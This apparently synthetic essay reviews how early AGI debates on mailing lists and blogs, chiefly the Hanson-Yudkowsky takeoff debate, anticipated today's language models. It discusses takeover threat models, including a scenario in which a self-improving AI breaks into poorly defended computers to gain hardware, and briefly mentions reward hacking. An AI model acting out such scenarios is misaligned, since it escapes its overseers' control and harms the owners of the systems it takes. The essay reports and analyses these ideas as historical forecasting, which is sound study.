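# How well early AGI debates anticipated today's language models

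## The mailing lists, the people and how their predictions can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and do the full range of tasks that people can. From the 1990s to the early 2010s, when nobody knew how to build one, a few hundred people argued on mailing lists and blogs about how AGI would arrive and what it would do. They disagreed about how fast it would improve, whether its makers would have to specify its goals exactly, whether it would be one system or a network of many, and whether it would simply understand what people mean. Language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The models of 2025 and 2026 are the first systems general enough to test much of this debate against.

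### The venues and the people

The earliest of the lists belonged to the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, traces them to Max More and Tom Morrow, who launched *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Most of the debate took place on the institute's mailing list, where members discussed AI alongside Mars, cryonics, nanotechnology and politics. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes an archive of 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over some eight years. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British *Observer*, described the Extropians as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". Bostrom concedes that the quality of the postings varied a great deal, but thinks the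 best threads were well ahead of anything in books or journals. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, was surprised by how much of the present argument about AI and human extinction was already on the list in 1996.

SL4 was narrower. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale Eliezer Yudkowsky devised for how startling an idea about the future is. An early member recalls in *My recollection of how this all got started* that the list split off from the Extropians so that people could talk coherently about the most startling ideas. By the same account, AGI was the biggest of these, and a main topic was whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. The list was moderated, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus"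 list, not a "free speech" one.

Ben Goertzel ran two more lists, one called AGI for people trying to build such systems and one called singularity for discussing the consequences. All these venues overlapped heavily. In June 2006, Yudkowsky sent his reply to a critic, the email *Two draft papers*, to SL4, the AGI list, the successor to the Extropians' list and a list for transhumanists.

The argument then moved to blogs. Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky also wrote for it. In November and December 2008 they debated "takeoff" there, meaning the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A "hard" takeoff takes hours to weeks, and a "soft" one takes years or decades. Yudkowsky called a hard takeoff inside a single system or project FOOM. He started LessWrong with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material, in February 2009 according to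 Timelines Wiki.

Six people matter most for what follows. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) in 2000 and argued that AGI would be dangerous unless its builders solved the problem of its goals first. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected machine intelligence to grow the way economies do, across many owners at once. Goertzel, a mathematician by training, ran AI companies, popularised the term AGI and organised the field's first conferences. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted governments to regulate AI and wanted machines to learn from a reward tied to human happiness. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, believed that a machine clever enough to be a threat could also tell when it had misread its instructions. Matt Mahoney, a specialist in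 data compression, thought that predicting text was a route to AI and that AGI would be a network of specialised systems.

### What they had to go on

In 2005 AI was a collection of programs that each did one thing. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. A car from Stanford drove itself 132 miles along a desert track in October 2005. Wang (2007) explains in *Artificial General Intelligence* that mainstream researchers had turned to such special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s, after several ambitious general projects failed. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, posted on SL4, Hibbard (2003) saw "lots of experiments but nothing approaching real intelligence". He thought real intelligence was decades away because no current research was making progress on what he called the grounding problem. He argued that a program cannot reason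 intelligently about horses until it has connected the word to the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses.

Researchers who did want a general machine often kept quiet about it. In the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Goertzel recalled learning at a 2006 workshop that many of them had private AGI projects they would not discuss for fear of their reputations. His working title for a book on the subject was "Real AI" until Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". About 40 people attended the 2006 workshop, by Wang's count, and they did not agree on what AGI was or how to achieve it.

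AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Papers* lists the 49 papers accepted for the first full conference, in 2008, and gives a fair idea of how varied the designs were. They included an extension of Soar (a long-running model of human problem-solving), a computable approximation to AIXI (a mathematical ideal of a rational agent that no computer can run exactly), an artificial brain to be assembled from evolved neural-network modules, and a scheme for teaching virtual animals in the online world Second Life. These designs had little in common, and none was a working general system that the others could examine. So when people on the lists argued about how an AGI would behave, they quite often argued from their own unbuilt designs, while Yudkowsky argued from human evolution and Hanson from economic history.

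### How developers make a language model

Today's language models are trained in two stages. Training starts with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At first these numbers are random, so the network's output is noise.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network a very large body of mostly human-written text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the developers measure how badly it did with a quantity called the loss. For a text of T tokens,

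loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

The loss is small when the network gave high probability to the tokens that followed. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. A whole run covers trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar and geography because they help it predict, without anyone entering them by hand. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn (2023) described developers putting "a significant fraction of all written human content" into models like GPT-4, and adjusting the share of computer code or foreign languages according to something close to folklore.

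A network fresh from pretraining continues text, which is not the same as being helpful. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions paired with good responses and then by reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that scores well on a reward signal becomes more likely. The model produces several attempts at a task, something scores them, and the procedure raises the probability of whatever the better attempts did. The scores can come from human raters or from a second network that imitates those raters. For mathematics and programming they often come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. (A model can also learn to score well in ways its designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking.)

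To make an agent, developers connect the finished model to an ordinary program that lets it use tools. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run code. The program executes the command and adds the result to the model's input text, which the model reads before writing the next command. This can go on for hundreds of steps. The model's parameters normally stay fixed throughout, so the agent keeps what it finds out only in its text or in files. This differs considerably from the "seed AI" that Yudkowsky's institute once hoped to build, a program designed to understand and rewrite its own code.

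### Who would have been more surprised?

A forecast about AI made in 2015 is weaker evidence of foresight than one made in 2005, because much of the answer was visible by 2015. The usual dividing line is AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose developers ran it on graphics chips, which let them make it far larger than earlier ones. This report counts posts from before AlexNet as predictions. It also counts a few texts from 2013 and 2014 in which the same people continue the same arguments, such as Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It treats anything they wrote later about their own record as commentary.

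1a3orn, a pseudonymous blogger, made the most careful attempt so far to score the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. 1a3orn worked from a single book of about 700 pages, which contains the blog posts, the transcript of a live rematch in 2011 and both men's later summaries. Using one document leaves less room to pick flattering or embarrassing quotations, and scoring two opponents together gives each a baseline. 1a3orn mostly kept to claims that the men had made more than once and on which strong evidence had since come in, then asked whether what happened would have surprised a person who believed Hanson more than a person who believed Yudkowsky, or the reverse.

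Probability theory has an exact version of this. If an outcome had probability p under a view, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. Suppose an outcome had a probability of 80 per cent under one view and 20 per cent under its rival. If it happens, it is two bits more surprising under the second view, and the evidence favours the first by four to one. Bold forecasts can gain or lose more on this measure than cautious ones, which seems right. Hanson, for instance, thought it only marginally more likely that computer copies of human brains would come before hand-built AI, so 1a3orn gave Yudkowsky only a little credit for expecting the reverse. But the debaters attached few numbers to their claims, so readers have to supply the probabilities, and their estimates differ.

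1a3orn found five predictions relatively easy to call, awarding two to Yudkowsky and three to Hanson. Two more depended too much on interpretation to award to either. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better", within a range from a draw to a clear win for Hanson, but admitted to having skimmed parts of the book and to a small sample. Two of Hanson's three winning predictions (that AI systems would be able to share what they had learned, and that improvements to one would carry over to others) are arguably nearly the same.

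Readers raised substantial objections. One commenter sided with Yudkowsky on sharing learned content, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse little. Another thought that Hanson's view, taken as a whole, implied that deep learning could not work at all, since he expected each skill to need its own engineering. A later reviewer, whose review was printed with the post, was harsher. The reviewer distinguished forecasters, who predict the future, from astrologers, who write things that will look like correct predictions afterwards, and argued that if people still dispute how a prediction came out once the time is up, it may have been astrology all along. Jotto999 (2022) had made a similar complaint in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a year before the post appeared.

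The reviewer has a point, but some of the predictions can still be scored. Hanson thought well of Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance. It would be hard now to score that disagreement in Hanson's favor. Other claims are harder to score, for various reasons.

Vagueness is the most common problem in scoring these predictions. Yudkowsky held that a few deep insights separated the AI of 2008 from human-level AI. He put the number at about ten in one place and at one or two in another, but neither he nor Hanson settled how big an idea must be to count as a deep insight. People on the lists knew about this problem. *The Problem with Futurism* (Hanson, 1998) takes up a thread from that year in which More was annoyed at a reporter for writing that futurists "rarely worry about exactly how or when their predictions will occur".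 More had only declined to date a breakthrough that depended on other breakthroughs nobody could time.

There was also a principled reason to predict in less detail. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Anti-singularity spam*, pointed out that each added detail can only lower a forecast's probability, since p(A and B) ≤ p(A). "Someone will create AI" must be more likely than "someone will create AI by reverse-engineering the human brain", even if the second sounds more convincing. He is right, but the safest forecasts also give later readers the least information. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was more specific. It included a numbered list of 100 technologies to expect by that date, which Open Philanthropy judged perhaps the easiest part of the book to evaluate. The AGI community did produce some dated forecasts. Baum, in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*,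 describes a survey of experts at the 2009 AGI conference on how long human-level AI would take. But most of the quarrels were about what AI would be like, and the date of its arrival has little bearing on that.

Hindsight affects the participants as well as their readers. Years after the debate, Yudkowsky recalled having argued to Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", as a hint that one simple design can cover many fields, and he took GPT-3 as confirmation. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere, but without a dated text it can't count as a prediction.

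The choice of examples can also bias the scoring. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* uses the cases that first came to its writer's mind. The writer suspected that they were a biased sample and eventually labelled them "cherry-picked". Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, handled this problem better by scoring the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which someone else had compiled. 1a3orn's use of a single book guards against selective quotation, but it leaves out Mahoney, Loosemore and Hibbard. Comparing only two people can also favour a view that is wrong, but less wrong than the other.

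Finally, some predictions are hard to score because they concern a stage nobody has reached. Hibbard expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, the point at which intelligence increases very quickly to very high levels. Yudkowsky expected a jump within weeks or hours "at some point in the development" of AI. Ten years of steady progress are consistent with both forecasts, because Yudkowsky expected the jump only after AI passed a threshold and didn't say when that would happen.

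Each point gets one of three verdicts, which allow for all this. A point is settled when events have plainly contradicted one side's view, so that its holder could keep it only by changing what it meant. This does not require logical refutation. Cyc still has paying customers and might conceivably succeed, as 1a3orn noted, but the point is still settled. A point is leaning when the evidence favours one side but a reasonable person could still hold the other view. It is open when the evidence does not yet favour either view, because both predicted what has happened so far or because the test has not come. If a claim has two fair readings, each gets its own verdict.

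## Fast local takeoff or shared growth: the case each side made

The takeoff debate began as a disagreement about how many good ideas AI needs. In September 1998, on the Extropians' list, Hanson objected to the idea that half a dozen big insights would account for most of the progress. If they did, he wrote, they would all fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since nothing like that was true, he thought the field must depend on many small insights that take years of reading and experience to pick up. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied by citing the biologist Orr, who had challenged the theory that evolution consists of many tiny mutations.

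Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky held much the same positions, but they were debating a larger question, whether a single AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Their posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), the book that 1a3orn scored. Yudkowsky expected FOOM to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He thought it would produce an AI far smarter than anything else, which could quickly develop technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom).

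### Yudkowsky: a program that works on itself

Yudkowsky's case starts from the idea that an AI could open and rewrite its own code, while people cannot inspect or rewrite the mechanisms behind their own thinking. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) points out that people remember a birthday party but have no memory of the hippocampus storing it.

In the same paper he compared how humans became intelligent with how an AI might. Evolution can't plan ahead, so our ancestors' brains became very complicated before they became general. Because designers can plan, he expected a successful project to begin with a mind that was general but primitive, "complete but imbecilic", and thought that whatever intelligence it had would become a tool for building more. He still expected this first mind to be complex. He blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single essence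 of intelligence, and wanted many specialised parts that depend on one another as organs do.

His December 2008 post "Recursive Self-Improvement" explains the mechanism with an example. Suppose a programmer asks a sufficiently good AI for a chess program. The AI uses what it knows about chess and programming, together with its own methods of thinking, much as a human would. Then the programmer asks for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is also a programming job, but the AI can use the result to replace the method by which it stores its own memories, so it starts the next job with a better memory.

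Yudkowsky thought an AI that rewrote its own source code would break with all of history. Natural selection built brains, but brains did not redesign natural selection. Brains then built science, but scientists still think with much the same brain as the first farmers. In both cases the process stayed nearly fixed while its products accumulated. He compared this to a search that leaps from island to island, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs". He allowed for a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed how evolution itself works. People often told him that humanity already improves itself. He answered that using agriculture to feed more inventors is different from rewriting your own source code, and that people have to accept this distinction before they can argue about whether the two will turn out alike.

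He also thought the hardware was already good enough. In a comment that December, he wrote that he suspected one could build a mind about as formidable as a human one on "a modern-day desktop computer, or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". His reasons were that evolution had not designed the brain very well, and that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, which he thought must make them very inefficient. He called this a rough eyeball estimate with "no real numbers behind it". If it was even roughly right, a team that found the right program would already own much more computing power than it needed.

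In "Hard Takeoff", another post from the same week, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers all over the internet, or rents a bigger cluster. Even if ten thousand times the hardware makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement runs on the larger machine. He compared an AI that expands five-thousandfold in five minutes with the brains of human ancestors, which took about five million years to grow fivefold.

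What such a project would lack was ideas. In his 2011 rematch with Hanson he took as his unit an insight the size of the one about causality in Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning, compared what an encyclopedia of cognitive science already explained with what it didn't, and guessed that about ten more would do. "Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either." He supported the low number with the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90 per cent of it junk by his reckoning. The brain, he said, is not a very complicated artefact next to Windows Vista. (The "one or two" he mentioned later in that debate answered a different question, about how many advantages in design an AI would need in order to outcompete everyone else.)

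### The multiplier k

Yudkowsky explained the effect of self-improvement with a bond. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the owner has received $30 after three years. The total y grows in a straight line with time t, at a fixed rate m:

y = m · t

If the owner buys more bonds with every payment, growth depends on how much has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m · y, which gives y = e^(m·t)

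This is compound interest. But compound interest carries on for ever, and self-improvement might not, so he also borrowed a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom sets off further neutrons. Call the average number k. At k = 0.9994 the reaction dies away, and at k = 1.0006 it grows without limit until something stops it. Applied to an AI, k is the size of each gain relative to the last. If the first gain is 1, the total after n rounds is

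1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1) = (k^n − 1) / (k − 1)

The table works this out for three fixed values of k, and for one that slips.

| How k behaves | Total after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 throughout | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 throughout | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 throughout | 15.9 | 1,164 | about 138,000 |
| Starts at 1.1, falls by 1% each round | 13.8 | 35 | 35 |

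A first gain of 1 never adds up to more than 10 when k is 0.9, but the total exceeds 1,000 by the fiftieth round when k is 1.1. The gap between the two is still modest after ten rounds, so someone watching the early stages could easily mistake one for the other. The last row is awkward for Yudkowsky because it starts out just like a FOOM, but k drops below 1 after ten rounds and the total stalls at 35.

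For k to stay above 1, each improvement has to make the AI better at finding further improvements, by enough to make up for the next one being harder to find. Getting better at an unrelated skill, such as chess, doesn't count. The process also can't be held up most of the time by steps that the AI doesn't speed up, such as building a chip factory, running a slow experiment or getting a person to approve each change.

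Yudkowsky acknowledged that programs could fail this test and gave two examples. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can produce a version of itself that runs perhaps 50 per cent faster, but only once, because the new version is no better at making compilers. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, revised its own rules of thumb, used the better rules to make a few more revisions, and then stopped improving.

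Yudkowsky's main evidence that an AI would do better was the evolution of the brain. Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure without any insight, yet going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Humans also don't need a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power, since our brains are only about three times the size expected for a primate as large as us. He concluded that blind search had not become drastically harder on the way to human intelligence, and that an intelligent search should do at least as well. This is real evidence, and Hanson never fully rebutted it. But it only covers progress up to the human level, and an AI in the middle of a FOOM would have to keep k above 1 well beyond that.

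Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or FOOM". A soft takeoff would need returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he thought very unlikely. He admitted some loopholes, such as the possibility that design by an intelligence would run into diminishing returns where evolution had not. He also doubted that anyone could solve the equations for a real AI, so a commenter called Phil asked how he could rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that an astronomer can estimate the size of the keyhole, the small region of space that the asteroid Apophis would have to pass through to hit the Earth, without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go.

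That is a decent answer, but k measures growth per round, not per day. At k = 1.1, fifty rounds take about two days if each round takes an hour, and more than four years if each takes a month. Growth per round is the same in both cases, but only the first would leave people no time to react. Yudkowsky partly conceded this in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions without the arguments for them. A processor of that period could do about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century, and he thought it would be odd for a FOOM to fall within that small range. But he added that his argument would still hold if a FOOM took two years. Hanson remarked that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

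Two of Yudkowsky's readers made objections that look better now than they probably did then. Tim pointed out that an AI might be able to improve only some parts of itself, as software tools had been doing to programs for decades. Yudkowsky replied that he had already made this point with his compiler example. But Tim also expected machines to take over the work of improvement gradually, with people involved for a long time, so there would be no particular day on which k passed 1. Another reader, luzr, thought that an AI's working code would be small and already well optimised. The mind itself would be a vast number of coefficients set by a learning process, as in a neural network, and the AI might be unable to make sense of them. This describes a language model rather well, since a model that can open its own file will find billions of numbers there.

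### Hanson: thousands of small advances

Hanson opened the November 2008 debate by asking readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool, which claimed to have found a set of tools that were useful for improving one another. The company planned to keep its improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince readers that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need something on the order of the invention of animal brains or human brains. He added that he would be suspicious if the company talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't.

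Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. He then led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools could ever put one small group ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's team seemed well placed to be that group. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

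Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because he did not think Engelbart had missed just a few key ideas. Good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of people who make and use them. Hanson asked why, if UberTool wasn't a reasonable worry, anyone should worry about a small team of AI minds, or a single one, doing the same.

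Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's results did not feed back strongly enough into what produced them. A team with a mouse and hypertext gets more done, but its members think with the same brains as before. (In terms of the multiplier, Engelbart's k was too low.) Hanson said he was not convinced that AIs would gain more from a head start than human teams with good tools do. This was close to their central disagreement, and neither had an AI to use as evidence.

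Hanson then listed what makes the winner's lead in a technological race large or small. The lead grows if early success helps a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if competitors buy parts from one another, share standards or learn what the others are doing. As far as anyone can tell, our form of life wiped out every other form on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he thought was mainly because information leaked more easily by then. In 2011 he guessed that farming spread about half through the first farmers taking over land and half through their neighbours copying them. Whether information would leak and be shared among AIs in this way became a separate dispute.

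Hanson expected fast change. He counted three great transitions in the human past (the arrival of humans, farming and industry), each of which had greatly raised the growth rate, and extrapolated to a fourth. Yudkowsky took him to be predicting an economy that doubles every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. Hanson doubted that any one project would have this growth to itself. In 2011 he again agreed that growth could become much faster, "with the entire world economy working together".

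Hanson also objected to Yudkowsky's method. He said that social scientists had long tested the ideas about innovation he relied on against many technologies, while nobody had tested Yudkowsky's new theory on anything, so he tried to test it himself. According to the theory, new optimisation processes, such as natural selection or human culture, cause the biggest accelerations. Changes to how such a process works, such as cells and sex in biology or writing and science among humans, cause smaller ones, and ordinary inventions cause the smallest.

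Hanson considered five dramatic events from the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two were of the middle kind, and none was of the top kind. More recent history fitted no better, since farming and industry raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans had. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming.

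Yudkowsky thought Hanson was reading too much into him, and admitted that he had not considered farming when he was thinking of major innovations. Hanson then asked, if changes of this sort did not cause the accelerations of the past, "why worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speedup then?" Yudkowsky never gave a good historical answer. His better reply was that history might be the wrong guide. He wrote that nobody should extrapolate the behaviour of a gas past the point at which it collapses into a black hole, and that an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking contains a feedback loop that the past did not. Hanson said that one can describe any new thing either as wholly new or as another case of something familiar, and that the question is which description is more useful. Both were right, which is partly why the debate went on so long.

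Hanson also had a different sort of machine in mind. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Emulations Go Foom*, LessWrong's summary of his post of 22 November 2008, he thought the most likely takeoff would come from emulations, copies of particular human brains that run on computers. Engineers would scan a brain in great detail and simulate it. They would not have to understand how it thinks, so they could manage without the ten insights. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling of the debate, calls the idea a bit weird and says it seemed so in 2008 too. But it followed from Hanson's view that a mind is powerful because of everything in it, since an emulation would start with all of that.

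### The rematch of 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at a private event held by Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011), the motion was that whoever first set off an intelligence explosion (a runaway improvement of AI) would soon hold a far bigger share of the resulting world than the first farmers or industrialists had held of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson didn't make much of his victory because he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

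The motion was about who would end up with what, and hardly about speed. Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small programming team, much like those that existed then, finds some deep new insights, adds them to what others have published, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

Hanson thought the case for a fast local takeoff overrated architecture, the basic design of a mind, and underrated content, meaning all the facts, routines and strategies inside it. He compared a mind to New York. Somebody could lay out a better city in the desert, with the roads and subways in the right places, but few people would move there. New York is good mostly because many people are already there doing specific things. In the same way, a clever new program in a basement would start out knowing hardly anything, and Hanson asked, "Where will all of this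 vast mental capacity that's inside them come from?"

Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as we do and know some things we don't, such as how to get ants out of an anthill with a stick. Yet there is no branch of science in which they outperform us because they have more of the relevant content. He argued that a small difference in architecture left them unable to compete. Hanson replied that people employ very few animal species, and choose those willing to take orders over the cleverest. He also credited much of our lead to culture, which has been building up for perhaps a million years. His summing-up, *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson 2011), added that science had needed enough people in contact with one another, but no change to the brain.

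Yudkowsky and Hanson then argued about speed. Yudkowsky held up a laptop and said that it ran at two billion cycles a second, against about two hundred for a neuron. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He said it would cover all the time since Socrates in about eight hours, though the correct figure is nearer 21. Hanson observed that people had owned fast computers for decades without much change in economic growth. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that those computers had been running spreadsheets, and that what mattered was the algorithm in people's heads.

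This exchange is more useful than most of the debate because Yudkowsky said what would change his mind. If nobody could build a better architecture than the brain or run it any faster, and if there was no way to produce knowledge faster than civilisation already does, then "the 'foom' scenario does go out the window". Hanson was willing to concede much of Yudkowsky's case, but he asked about rival projects. They would all have fast machines and good software too, he argued, so the winner would need an advantage that nobody else could match or copy within a few weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a separate question. He thought one project was much more likely to get far ahead if some undiscovered program could produce knowledge millions of times faster. That is plausible, but it does not follow automatically.

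### Goertzel: years rather than hours

Goertzel accepted Yudkowsky's feedback loop but doubted that it would run as quickly. *Webmind* (Goertzel, 2001) described an AI system that his company of the same name had been building until it went out of business that March. Once the system could hold a conversation and learn from experience, he proposed to teach it programming and AI theory, which he thought it might find easier than weather, sex or politics. It could then work on its own code, and each improvement would increase its capacity to make the next. He expected this to produce exponential growth, but said that he did not know the exponent and that getting from the first deliberate self-modification to superhuman intelligence would probably take "years rather than hours".

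Nine years later, Goertzel (2010) attacked the Singularity Institute's view directly in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, although he had until recently held the title of the institute's director of research. He defined the Scary Idea as the belief that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He complained that he had never seen the argument for it written out clearly, so he wrote one himself. Its premises were that few possible minds are friendly to humans, that human values are fragile, that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and that such a takeoff will probably go badly unless the builders have proved the design safe.

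He thought the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He considered a hard takeoff possible and did not claim to know the odds, but he thought it "very unlikely" until some AGI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected the path to that level to be "somewhat gradual, not extremely sudden", which would give researchers time to experiment with early AGIs and learn which features made them dangerous. He was a lot more worried about nasty people using those early systems for massive destruction than about a hard takeoff.

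Yudkowsky put the threshold lower. In his list of positions, he wrote that an AI could strongly improve itself once it was slightly better than human and able to write its own textbooks on AI theory, or "probably considerably before" that. The jump might then begin before the AI had impressed anybody, and the world would get little warning. In Goertzel's version, people would have some years with an AI plainly as clever as they are. The two views therefore differ on whether an AI of obviously human ability appears before any sudden jump, which people can look for.

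By 2012 the institute itself seemed willing to leave the speed of takeoff open, at least for the sake of a conversation. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, listed what he and Goertzel already agreed on, including a transformation of the world after "a slow or hard takeoff".

### The forecasts with dates

Most of these claims had no dates. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the critic Ben Garfinkel collected several dated ones, which held up badly. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". He hoped superintelligence would come first, because he saw it as the only protection. In 2001 he and his colleagues expected their own AI to pass the human level between 2005 and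 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", but their institute never built such an AI.

The institute also planned a new programming language for the purpose, called Flare. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Garfinkel had not evaluated the language, but thought this looked quite overconfident.

In his defense, Yudkowsky called the 2001 forecast "only a guess", and his website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That disclaimer covers both failed dates, but not his efforts in 2005, when he was still recruiting programmers on the understanding that his latest theory of AI, a successor to the one in his 2002 paper, might let a few brilliant people build AGI. His belief that a small group with the right theory could succeed therefore outlasted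 the dates, and he took it into the debate with Hanson.

Garfinkel's main complaint about that debate was that Yudkowsky's reasons were much too weak for what he was predicting. Hanson had asked whether Yudkowsky meant growth by twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^20) in a week. Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right, except perhaps for the very end. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. Garfinkel thought even this smaller claim was extreme and needed very strong evidence, which the size of the genome did not provide. Ten million lines of code might be enough to train a machine that can do anything a person can, but the training could still take an enormous amount of computing power. Computing power would then be the bottleneck, and a team in a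 basement would not have enough of it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly to the critique. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that anyone who makes big claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that people who make no bold claims look better only because they have no record. Ngo thought readers should use thinkers like Yudkowsky to decide which arguments to take seriously, not to settle on a probability. Garfinkel replied that being unusually original and being unusually well calibrated are different things. Both points seem right, but a forecast has to be scored on calibration. Garfinkel later narrowed the claim about takeoff, saying that it had been unreasonable in the early 2000s to be very confident of a fast one because its supporters had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. This leaves open whether a fast takeoff will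 happen.

Goertzel, like Yudkowsky, was optimistic. He wrote in April 2001 that with funding his team could finish the first version of Webmind in 9 to 24 months. He thought a version competitive with humans might follow within a couple of years, and one dramatically smarter than humans a few years after that. None of these versions appeared. The forecast is hard to call simply wrong because it depended on funding, but in 2010 he was still describing human-level AGI as something in the future. Hanson was more cautious, saying in the 2011 debate that much more of the world's intelligence would move into machines "within a century".

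## Text prediction and a network of specialists: Mahoney's case

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Goertzel argued about machines that nobody had built, so they could test little of what they said. Matt Mahoney, the data-compression specialist on the AGI list, had an idea he could test on an ordinary computer. In 1999 he argued that a program that predicts text well enough can pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that how well a program compressed text would show how close it was to passing. In 2008 he proposed a design for an AGI made of many small specialists that would pass messages to one another.

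### The argument of 1999

Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, described the Turing test with three probability distributions. L is the distribution of a human's answers to the judge's questions, M is the distribution of the machine's answers, and J is what the judge expects a human to answer. He compared them by cross-entropy, which measures how surprising answers drawn from a distribution P are, on average, to someone who expects Q:

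H_Q(P) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x)

The machine wins when its answers surprise the judge less than the human's do:

H_J(M) < H_J(L)

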